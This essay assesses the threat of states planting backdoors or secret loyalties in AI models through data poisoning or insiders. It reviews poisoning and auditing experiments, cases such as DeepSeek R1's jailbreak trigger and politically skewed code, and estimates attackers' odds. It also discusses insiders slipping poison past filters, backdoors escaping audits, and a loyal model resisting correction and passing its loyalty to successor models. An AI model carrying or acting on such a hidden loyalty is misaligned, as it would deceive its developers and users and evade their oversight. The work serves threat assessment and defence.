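The best-supported payload is a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to answer one set phrase with another, and after fewer than 900 examples it did so every time. Hu and colleagues planted a command that was always the same, but it gave the attacker a way into the user's computer, and a human operator could take over from there. A state may therefore be able to get open-ended control of a system from a backdoor that needs no judgement from the model.

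The evidence that a backdoor can make a model write flawed code only in chosen settings is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code, but the trigger was a year stated in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues used a version of the same task, with one well-known kind of web vulnerability. The coding agent in the 2028 scenario has to do much more: recognise an American project from indirect signs, write a different subtle flaw each time, and do so rarely enough to escape notice.

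Researchers have shown parts of this separately, but nobody seems to have combined them in a model poisoned from the outside. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists as open the closely related question of whether innocent-looking data could teach a model to insert a vulnerability only where a reviewer would have trouble finding it. Better coding models should make this easier, since a model that is good at finding subtle flaws is probably also good at writing them.

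The evidence is weakest for backdoors that make a model serve a principal in open-ended ways. In the closest experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained models to have a narrow loyalty to one politician. Even this took about 60,000 training conversations, and the models then acted as intended in roughly 70% of test cases. The rate was almost the same for models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The behaviour was also fragile. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller proportion of poison. These models acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of test conversations, but in at most 3% of their conversations with an automated auditing agent. The researchers suspect that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour.

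A full secret loyalty requires far more of the model, which has to judge for itself when and how to help the principal. A modest amount of poisoned data can at most direct abilities the model already has, so it won't teach a model to make these judgments. A state that wants this kind of backdoor therefore needs the developer to build a capable enough model first, and Banerjee and Aarne thought in 2026 that nobody had yet done so.

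*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce the broader kinds of loyalty. In a January 2026 note on data poisoning, Forethought argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, partly because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors.

### Would a planted loyalty stay within its limits?

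Even a capable model might learn something the attacker didn't intend. The best-known example is what Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing explicit about values. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. This is a particular problem for a state, because insecure code is one of the payloads it would most want. If training a model to write insecure code also makes it express such views, the developer will notice.

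Banerjee replies that there is little evidence that this is an obstacle in practice, because the loyalties planted by Lamerton and Roger and by Draganov and colleagues behaved as intended. The figures mostly support Banerjee on narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's main models almost never acted for the wrong politician, but their training data included many examples of situations in which the model should refuse. A version trained without those examples acted for the wrong politician, usually one politically similar to the right one, in 19% of cases, though Lamerton and Roger think the true figure may be nearer 13%. It also acted in 22% of the conversations where the conditions for acting were absent.

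In Phantom Transfer, the effect also spread to related answers. GPT-4.1's score for Catholicism rose from 64% to 88% when Draganov and colleagues also counted answers such as "Christianity" or "Eastern Orthodoxy". This spread hardly matters when the target is a religion, but it might when the target is a government. A model meant to help one intelligence service could sometimes help its allies as well, which would be hard to explain.

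An attacker can evidently keep a narrow loyalty within bounds by teaching the model where to stop, though this takes more data and the attacker has to anticipate the likely mistakes. An open-ended loyalty would be much harder to limit this way, because the model could face almost any situation. No published experiment seems to have tried it, so Banerjee's optimism about the attacker's chances is untested in the cases that would matter most.

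### How far are these experiments from a frontier model?

The largest models trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 215 times as many. The agents that Hu and colleagues followed from pre-training through the end of training had at most 4 billion. Some researchers fine-tuned much larger models, including GPT-4.1, but they started with a finished model and had full control over the fine-tuning data.

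Nobody knows whether poisoning becomes more or less effective at frontier scale. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% in one with 4 billion. Souly and colleagues found hardly any difference between sizes. Zhan and colleagues found no clear pattern, and larger Gemma 2 models seem to have been more resistant than smaller ones. Extending any of these trends to models several hundred times larger would be rash.

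How much text an attacker must plant depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker needs about 420,000 tokens. If the attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker needs 10 billion tokens, or around 6 million documents of the same length. One person could write 250 documents, but planting 6 million would be a major operation with many more chances of discovery. Carlini and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia suggests that a share this large may be possible, but they studied how to get material into a dataset, not what happens to it afterwards.

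Hu and colleagues found some evidence for the more worrying possibility. The backdoor still worked occasionally in their largest model when they cut the poison to one part in 200,000 of their dataset, or about 500,000 tokens. But they kept the dataset the same size, so the result can't show whether the amount of poison or its share of the data mattered.

The experiments also leave out much of what a developer does. Researchers usually put poisoned data directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get it past the developer's filters. Post-training at a leading company is also likely to be much longer and more varied than in these papers; Zhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for only 150 steps. More clean training might weaken a backdoor further, although in their experiment fine-tuning weakened it and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

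An intelligence service would, however, have more money and patience than a small research team. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty they trained into their model more reliable. A state with people inside the developer could study the filters. If it could also replace the finished model with an altered copy, it would avoid the filters and most of the later training. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies could not reliably prevent such a swap.

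### Has anyone backdoored a real model?

The most frequently cited case involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In January 2025, R1 turned out to drop its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Pliny the Liberator by name and told the model to free itself. Pliny is a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, and had published a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that the prompt worked without an internet connection. They conclude that R1 must have learned from the GitHub collection, and call this a real case of data poisoning.

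They observed that a prompt worked, but they don't report finding the collection in DeepSeek's training data or trying the same prompt with a different name. They may well be right about where R1 learned of Pliny, since developers do train on public code, but R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. In Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, researchers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's models with three general techniques that needed little or no specialist knowledge.

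Poisoning is also easy to confuse with prompt injection. At about the same time, Pliny got another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, to recite obscene lyrics. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said this worked because the model's search tool found text that Pliny had posted online months earlier, so the text did not need to be in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, but the published evidence does not establish this.

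Even if the poisoning explanation is correct, R1's behaviour wouldn't be much use to a state. R1 refuses less often when someone types the prompt, but anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. The behaviour also gives the state no control over a bank or ministry that runs R1, unless the state can get the prompt to that copy. Such a password would be more useful in a closed model. Forethought worries that an insider could use one to make a developer's own monitoring models serve the insider's purposes. The R1 case makes it more plausible that text on a public website can affect a commercial model some months later, which is how an outside attacker would have to begin.

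A second case looks more like a loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can favour a particular person without anyone planting the behaviour.

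Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a state has backdoored a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne would have had good reason to mention such a case, but their example of an attack that has already happened is Pliny. Some backdoors may exist undetected, since a successful one would be hard to find. But it would be understandable if states had not yet made much use of them, because a state might be able to get the simple responses that researchers can reliably plant through ordinary hacking instead. Nobody has shown how to build the open-ended loyalty that ordinary hacking can't provide.

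## Which model would a state tamper with, and whom would it reach?

Hackers usually have to break into one organisation at a time. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined 2028 scenario, this is why Chinese intelligence turns to AI. In the scenario, it has spent billions of dollars finding flaws and planting backdoors in ordinary software, but each target takes separate work and defenders keep repairing the flaws. If a handful of coding agents write most American software, tampering with one of them could affect the whole economy. This is the main argument for backdooring a model, and its strength depends on how many people use the model and how many of them the state cares about.

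### How many people use the leading models?

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and about 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's developer conference. In July, CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* had reported just over a billion people and two million businesses.

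Most of these people would be of little use to a foreign state. A backdoor that puts flaws into software, for example, would not affect someone asking for a recipe. Just over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report from December. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, had about 35 million weekly users in September, or 3% of the total.

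Banerjee and Aarne cite large technology companies' reports that AI generated 25% to 30% of their new code, a share that is probably much higher by now. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 90% of developers used AI coding tools in 2025. Several companies' models write this code, so no single backdoor would reach all of it.

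Governments have taken up AI quickly too. In an Ernst & Young survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Before the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also reports that Mazol plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks.

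Other counts of GenAI.mil's users differ from Mazol's. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another senior official a day or so later. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, but that appears to be the number who were allowed to use it. An attacker would care most about the half million who rely on it.

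### How many of them matter?

Suppose a million organisations use AI models, but only 500 of them matter to the attacker. If 40% of those 500 use the altered model, and half of those 200 give it work worth corrupting, the backdoor reaches 100 organisations worth targeting. If the model also has 40% of the whole market, 400,000 organisations use it, but only those 100 are useful to the attacker.

The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

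| What changes | Organisations that matter | Share using this model | Share giving it work worth corrupting | Useful reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| Another million organisations start using AI, none of them targets | 500 | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| The targets spread their work over more models | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Most targets use AI only for routine paperwork | 500 | 40% | 10% | 20 |
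| The attacker will rob any company with money | 50,000 | 40% | 50% | 10,000 |

A popular model is a good target for a state that can profit from almost any victim, such as North Korea when it steals to fund itself. It would also suit a state that wants to cause as much disruption as possible in a war. For espionage, popularity with the general public hardly matters, and a less popular model may be the better choice if the ministry the state wants to spy on uses it.

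Access to a hundred organisations can still be very valuable to a state, as the SolarWinds operation showed. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. Anne Neuberger, who was leading the White House's response, said in February 2021 that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the altered software. The hackers were known to have then compromised nine federal agencies, including the Treasury, and about 100 companies, which together made up roughly 0.6% of the organisations that had downloaded it.

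Those hackers could pick the valuable victims and leave the others alone because their code reported which network it had landed on. A backdoored model might not offer this advantage. A model that writes a flaw into a bank's software doesn't normally report it to anyone, so the state would have to search for its own flaws. The state could instead use a payload that contacts it, like the planted command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but that would be easier to catch because security teams watch for unexpected outgoing connections.

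Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a state with insiders at many Western companies could have them place the trigger where the model will read it. This would let the state aim the backdoor at particular companies, but it would again need an insider at each one, and an insider who can edit a company's code may be able to plant a flaw without using the model.

A state that backdoors a model can quickly lose access to its target if the target switches to another model, as the Pentagon did. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. That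 included all the work on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that American forces use. A state that had spent years backdooring Claude to get into Maven would have lost that access because of the contract dispute.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the move, said relying on one model had been a mistake. The department now buys from several developers, which cuts the reach of any one backdoor and lets it check one developer's model against another's.

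How people use a model matters as much as whether they have it. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil lacked the connections needed to build agents or work inside an email inbox. According to Harper, staff had made 100,000 agents on the platform by April, which is hard to reconcile with that complaint, though the agents may have been simple. A model without those connections can't do much direct damage to other systems. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work that they hadn't run through AI at least once. In that office, a model that slanted its advice could influence every piece of work, even if it had access only to the text.

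### A closed model run by its developer

The leading American developers run their models on servers they control, so an altered model reaches every customer as soon as it goes live. Once the developer finds a backdoor, it can withdraw the altered model just as fast by restoring an older one, and its customers don't have to do anything.

The developer also keeps logs. If investigators work out what the trigger was, they can search past conversations for it and find which customers received tampered answers. If the state had to send the trigger through its own account, the logs might also show who was using it. Some customers have agreements that limit what the developer stores, and they may well be the ones a state most wants to reach.

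Separate copies for governments are harder for the company to monitor. The models on GenAI.mil are special versions for government use, and a copy on a top-secret network presumably sends few or no records back to the company, so a backdoor might go unnoticed there for longer. But the state would have trouble getting a trigger to that copy or information out of it, so it would need a payload that works without any contact, such as playing down a threat in an intelligence summary. The extra training for government use might also remove the backdoor, as clean fine-tuning mostly did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

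### A popular open-weight model

Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't make anyone install it and usually don't know who has the old one. Other companies also build these models into products whose users may not know which model they are using. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that several widely used programming tools already include Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. A backdoored open-weight model could therefore stay in use for years after someone discovers the backdoor.

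The same openness helps defenders. Anyone can download the weights, test them millions of times in private and retest them when someone invents a better detection method. A backdoor in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand every method researchers later invent, while one in a closed model only has to escape notice until the developer retires the model. If researchers do find a backdoor in an open-weight model, the evidence is on thousands of computers.

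People also change open-weight models after downloading them, so the attacker can't be sure that a given copy still has the planted behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek R1 with several other models, mostly Western, on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, and R1's answers differed markedly from the others. The copy of R1 that Amazon hosts did not show this difference. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, neither version stood out. Whatever the reason, somebody who tested only one version would have been wrong about the other.

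Some behaviour does carry over to derived models. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing models on its answers, and CrowdStrike found that the smaller model it tested had much the same biases as the original, often in a more extreme form. A backdoor with a rare trigger may be less likely to spread this way, since it wouldn't show in most of the answers the smaller model learns from.

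Open-weight models are also somewhat behind the best closed ones. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI (2026) rated it about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

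Kimi K3 followed in July. UK and US government testers found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. An organisation that needs the strongest model for difficult security work will therefore probably pay for a closed one. An organisation that doesn't want its data to leave its premises may choose an open-weight model anyway, and such organisations could be very interesting to a spy.

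The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China could reach their users by tampering with a domestic model. Any other state would have to tamper with a Chinese company's model to reach those users.

### A model built in the attacker's own country

A state may not need to break into a company under its own jurisdiction, because it can order the company to cooperate or place its own people there. The filters and later training that hinder an outsider would then hardly matter, and the state could test the finished model and try again if the backdoor didn't work.

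The best-known evidence that something like this might already have happened comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. In 2025 it gave DeepSeek R1 a set of 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, including one with nothing added. Another AI model then graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

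When prompts contained no politically sensitive references, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. That rate was not unusually high, since a Western open model's was 16%, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

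CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is closer. Each combination produced 250 answers, and this one had 68 vulnerable answers where about 48 would have been normal. With 121 combinations, one or two might differ by that much through luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the subjects with the worst code were ones that the Chinese government is known to dislike.

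CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek probably added training to comply. From this training, R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and then behaved worse in general when they appeared in a prompt. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to be sure.

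An even simpler explanation is that small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the security of the code a model writes, for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found this in several model families, both American and Chinese. This effect could explain some of the differences between CrowdStrike's prompts, but not why the politically sensitive ones produced the least secure code.

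The code itself doesn't look like the work of an intelligence service either. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote a payment program with serious security flaws for a Tibetan financial institution. The program also wasn't valid code, which would hinder a spy who needs the victim to install it. In another example, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with an administration page that anyone could open. Any hacker who found the page could use it, and a competent programmer would probably notice the mistake quickly.

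A later study comes closer to what a state might want. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* In the main comparison, each model built an administration tool, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. The firm also recorded how often the models refused to write code for American agencies on subjects sensitive to Beijing.

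| Model | Change in vulnerabilities for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Up about 130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Up 20% or less | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Up 20% or less | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Down 18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's result is alarming because "a US government agency" is the kind of trigger that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, but it is one result on one task. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs, and because of refusals it could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. The firm also sells AI evaluation services and works for the government, as Help Net Security points out, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It nevertheless states in its technical appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors".

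The table also gives little support to the idea that political training makes the code worse, though four models are too few to settle the question. If political training were the cause, we might expect the models that refuse most often to write the worst code for American agencies. MiniMax M2.5 refused most, but its code got only slightly worse, while Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the time and its code didn't get worse at all.

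CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. When given a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

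None of these findings is evidence of a planted backdoor, although ordinary tests would be unlikely to trigger one. Poor security also doesn't favor China the way a Chinese backdoor would. If an agent obeys almost anyone's malicious instructions, American and Russian hackers can exploit it as easily as Chinese ones. The weakness isn't common to all Chinese models either, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

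### What the state's own industry would lose

If investigators find that China has tampered with an American model, American companies lose customers and Chinese ones may gain them. In the 2028 scenario, Chinese AI and software companies win a larger share of the world market after the discovery. Discovery of tampering in a Chinese model would have the opposite effect, because customers could no longer trust the developer and would probably suspect every other Chinese developer subject to the same government.

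China has a good deal to lose if someone discovers a backdoor in one of its models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. American programmers use Chinese models because they are cheap. Discovery could end much of this business, and governments might order companies to remove the models from existing products. Help Net Security mentions the American effort to remove Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which has cost billions of dollars and was still under way in 2026.

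Suspicion alone has already put some useful targets out of China's reach. The Pentagon and some other US agencies have barred Chinese models from government systems, and Booz Allen wants the government to block them by default there and in critical infrastructure. A backdoor in Qwen might therefore reach many small software companies but few of the ministries and defence contractors that Chinese intelligence cares about most. It could still reach some of these ministries and contractors indirectly, through suppliers who use Qwen to write software for them. It would also be more useful in countries without such bans.

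American companies' models have the widest reach, including among foreign governments and businesses, and an American agency might be able to alter one without breaking in. But the American AI industry also has the most foreign business to lose. Russia, Iran and North Korea have less to lose because they have no comparable industry. They also have few models that anyone abroad would use, so they would have to tamper with someone else's.

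I would be surprised if China risked its whole AI industry for routine espionage. It might take that risk for something more valuable, such as access to an enemy's military software shortly before a war, when it would expect to lose its customers in that country anyway.

### Harm to the state's own citizens and allies

China is fairly well protected from a backdoor in an American model. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service and has not approved any American frontier model, according to Help Net Security. Few Chinese ministries or banks are therefore likely to depend on one openly.

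The protection isn't complete, because Chinese AI companies have been training their own models on Claude's outputs. Behaviour that Chinese intelligence planted in Claude might therefore end up in Chinese models, though a general bias is more likely to spread this way than a backdoor with a rare trigger. And if a tampered model writes a flaw into a program that companies everywhere use, Chinese companies will be running it too. The state could warn them, but a sudden rush to repair an obscure program might reveal the flaw.

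The danger is greater with a home-built model, because the state's own people are likely to be among its heaviest users. A trigger set off by signs of an American customer would leave most of the state's own people unaffected, if the model had learned the distinction properly. Lamerton and Roger's model sometimes failed to hold back when it had not been trained on examples of when to do so. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger might also be able to use it against Chinese users.

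A state would find it harder to protect its allies than itself. It could keep a tampered model out of its own ministries without giving a reason, but it can't easily tell friendly governments to avoid the model without revealing why. Some states may accept the damage, as Russia evidently did when its NotPetya malware spread far beyond Ukraine and hit Russian companies too.

### Could a loyal model extend its reach to its successors?

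Forethought and others worry that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models. If so, a state would need to tamper only once to reach the users of every later version, including people who had never used the original.

Developers already use their models to help build new ones by generating training data, grading other models' answers and writing the software that runs the training. A model loyal to a state could use any of these jobs to favour that state, for example by adding training examples that teach the same loyalty. For now, people direct the work and can check it. The concern is about a future in which AI systems do most of it and produce more than anyone can read.

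For the argument to hold, the model must have open-ended loyalty, which no published experiment has produced, because a backdoor that only inserts a fixed flaw gives the model no reason to copy the backdoor into new models. The model must also understand how its developer trains new models and have enough control over that training to affect the result. Its additions must get past the developer's filters, and the new model's loyalty must survive any later training.

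The loyalty also has to survive updates to the model, which may weaken it before the model can pass it on. An attacker might try to make the model resist these changes, for instance by behaving differently when it detects an attempt to correct it. But this resistance may attract attention that the attacker wants to avoid.

Even a high chance of success at each step falls quickly over several generations. Suppose the loyalty has to pass through five new models in a row:

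| Chance of passing to each new model | Chance that the fifth successor is loyal |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |

These figures assume that each generation is equally difficult, but a more capable model might be better at passing on its loyalty, and the developer might get better at catching it. The loyalty could also change between generations. If each model learns a slightly different version of what its principal wants, the state may end up with a powerful model that serves an aim nobody chose, and with no simple way to correct it.

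A loyalty that spread in this way would normally stay within one company, since rival developers train their models separately. It could spread further through distillation if other companies trained on the loyal model's outputs. Draganov and colleagues showed that a preference can pass between different companies' models through text that never mentions it. It is unknown whether a full loyalty could do the same, and a state hoping for this would have to accept that developers in its own country might also copy the model.

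## How likely is a backdoor never to be useful?

The state gains nothing from a backdoor unless a series of steps all succeed, and some of them have to happen months later in organisations it doesn't control. The probabilities of these steps multiply, as they do when a loyalty is passed down through successive models.

### Eight things have to go right

Suppose a state wants to get into a foreign ministry by tampering with the coding model that the ministry's programmers use. At least eight conditions have to hold:

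| Condition | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The planted material survives filtering | The developer's filters remove it, or the developer never collects it |
| The model learns the behaviour | There is too little material, or the model learns something else from it |
| The behaviour survives later training | Clean fine-tuning weakens it |
| It escapes testing | Somebody finds it before release |
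| The target uses the model | The ministry buys a rival's model |
| The trigger occurs there | The programmers never write anything that sets it off |
| Someone acts on the output | A reviewer rejects the flawed code |
| The effect reaches the state in usable form | The flaw ends up on a network the state can't get to |

If each of the eight conditions has a 70% chance of holding, the operation has about a 6% chance of success (0.7⁸). At 90% each, the chance is 43%, and an even chance would require about 92% each. These percentages are only illustrative. Researchers have measured how well small models learn and keep a backdoor, with very mixed results, but there is almost no public evidence on how often the later conditions hold.

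Multiplying the eight figures gives the right answer only if each is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones did. Estimating them separately can go badly wrong, because some of the conditions tend to hold or fail together. If half of all operations are expert, with a 90% chance at each step, and half are clumsy, with a 50% chance, the average at each step is 70%. Multiplying eight 70% chances gives about 6%, but about 22% of operations succeed, nearly all of them expert. A defender facing a first-rate intelligence service therefore has little reason to be reassured by a low average success rate.

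Making one condition more likely can also make another less likely. A rarer trigger is less likely to appear in the developer's tests, but it is also less likely to appear at the ministry. If it raises the chance of escaping the tests from 70% to 90% but cuts the chance of occurring at the ministry from 70% to 50%, the chance of both falls from 49% to 45%.

### What an insider can improve

An outsider might get past a good filter by planting enough poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne start from Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents and calculate that an attacker would need 250,000 if the developer's filter caught 99.9% of them. That would still be only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any that researchers have tested. It also ignores the risk of detection.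 The filter would catch nearly 250,000 documents with something in common, and a developer who looked at what it was removing might well notice.

An insider doesn't need that volume, because someone who can see the filters can tell what will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet their post-training data less thoroughly than web data because they expect attackers to come from outside. An insider may also know which tests the model must pass. Banerjee thinks a loyalty is most likely to survive if someone adds it near the end of training, which only an insider or intruder could arrange, but developers keep training their models after release.

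All of this helps with the four conditions that concern the model: filtering, learning, later training and testing. An insider at the developer has much less influence over what the ministry buys, what its programmers type or whether they check the code. If each of those other conditions had a 70% chance of being met, the operation would succeed only 24% of the time, even if the insider made the first four certain.

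The state can improve those odds by accepting any of several organisations as a target. The model conditions either hold for every organisation that uses the model or fail for all of them, but the other four can fail at one organisation and hold at another. The table is based on the assumption that an insider raises the probability of each model condition to 95% and leaves every other condition at 70%.

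| | One particular target | Any one of ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 6% | 22% |
| Insider | 20% | 76% |

On these numbers, an outsider who would settle for any of ten ministries is about as likely to succeed as an insider who needs one in particular. The right-hand column overstates the chance of success because it treats the ten ministries as independent. If the model's flawed code is easy to spot, reviewers will probably spot it in all ten.

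### Working without feedback

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the web can't check whether it got into a model's training data, because the leading American developers don't publish theirs. The attacker can't find out what happened to the text until the model is released, and may not even then.

It is hard to judge how much poison to use without observing the training. Lamerton and Roger repeatedly tested their simplest backdoor, a set answer to a set phrase, as they trained it. The backdoor hardly worked after 640 training examples and worked every time after 896. But at around 1,000 examples, the model also gave the planted answer to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the phrase. This rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. An attacker who supplied just enough poison for the backdoor to work would therefore have had one whose misfires exposed it. Lamerton and Roger could see the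 misfires and keep training, but an outsider gets one attempt per model and can't test the backdoor during training.

Once the model is on sale, the attacker can try the trigger, but a failed test doesn't prove much. If the backdoor works on 8% of attempts, which is possible for the best agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needs 28 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once. Each attempt leaves the developer with a record linking an account to a strange phrase that investigators may later search for. Even a successful test doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will work inside the ministry's own software, where the model may behave differently.

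Attackers who can run the model themselves avoid most of these problems. They include anyone who has tampered with an open-weight model and a state working through a domestic company. An insider at a closed developer may be able to test the model before release, but only on the company's computers, where colleagues and security staff may notice the tests.

Banerjee sees some hope for defenders because an attacker will usually want to confirm that a loyalty has taken hold. Some test must therefore reveal it, and defenders might find the same test. But the attacker's test may depend on knowing the trigger, which could be as hard for defenders to guess as a password.

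### Can auditors find a backdoor by questioning the model?

Lamerton and Roger tried to find out how much an auditor would need to know. They audited their three main models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and three others trained on more diluted data, in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total.

They used five methods that need no access to the weights. They asked the model directly about its loyalties. They wrote the opening words of its answer and let it continue, and did the same with a private scratchpad where it planned its answer. They had it continue raw text outside the usual chat format. They also had it write both sides of a conversation, so that it questioned itself. They collected 30 responses per method from each model and checked every apparent success by hand.

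| What the auditor knows | Best result on the main models | Best result on the diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 17% | 3% |

Telling the auditor what activated the loyalty made no difference. Only the politician's name helped, and once the auditor had it, direct questions worked about as well as any cleverer method. Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones at any of these four levels.

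At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the activating conditions. Petri then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, more than the version trained to be loyal. Weak models produce all kinds of answers to extreme prompts, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison even when it already knows what to look for.

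The zeros in the table are bad for auditors, but they may also be a problem for an attacker. The diluted models acted on their loyalty in over half of the test conversations written to test for it, but almost never in Petri's. If a loyalty doesn't appear when an auditor sets up the right situation, it may not appear when a real user does either.

Auditors do better when the hidden behaviour is less narrow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

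With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58%. Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were fairly easy to catch. On average, investigations succeeded only 22% of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool did much better than ordinary chat on these models.

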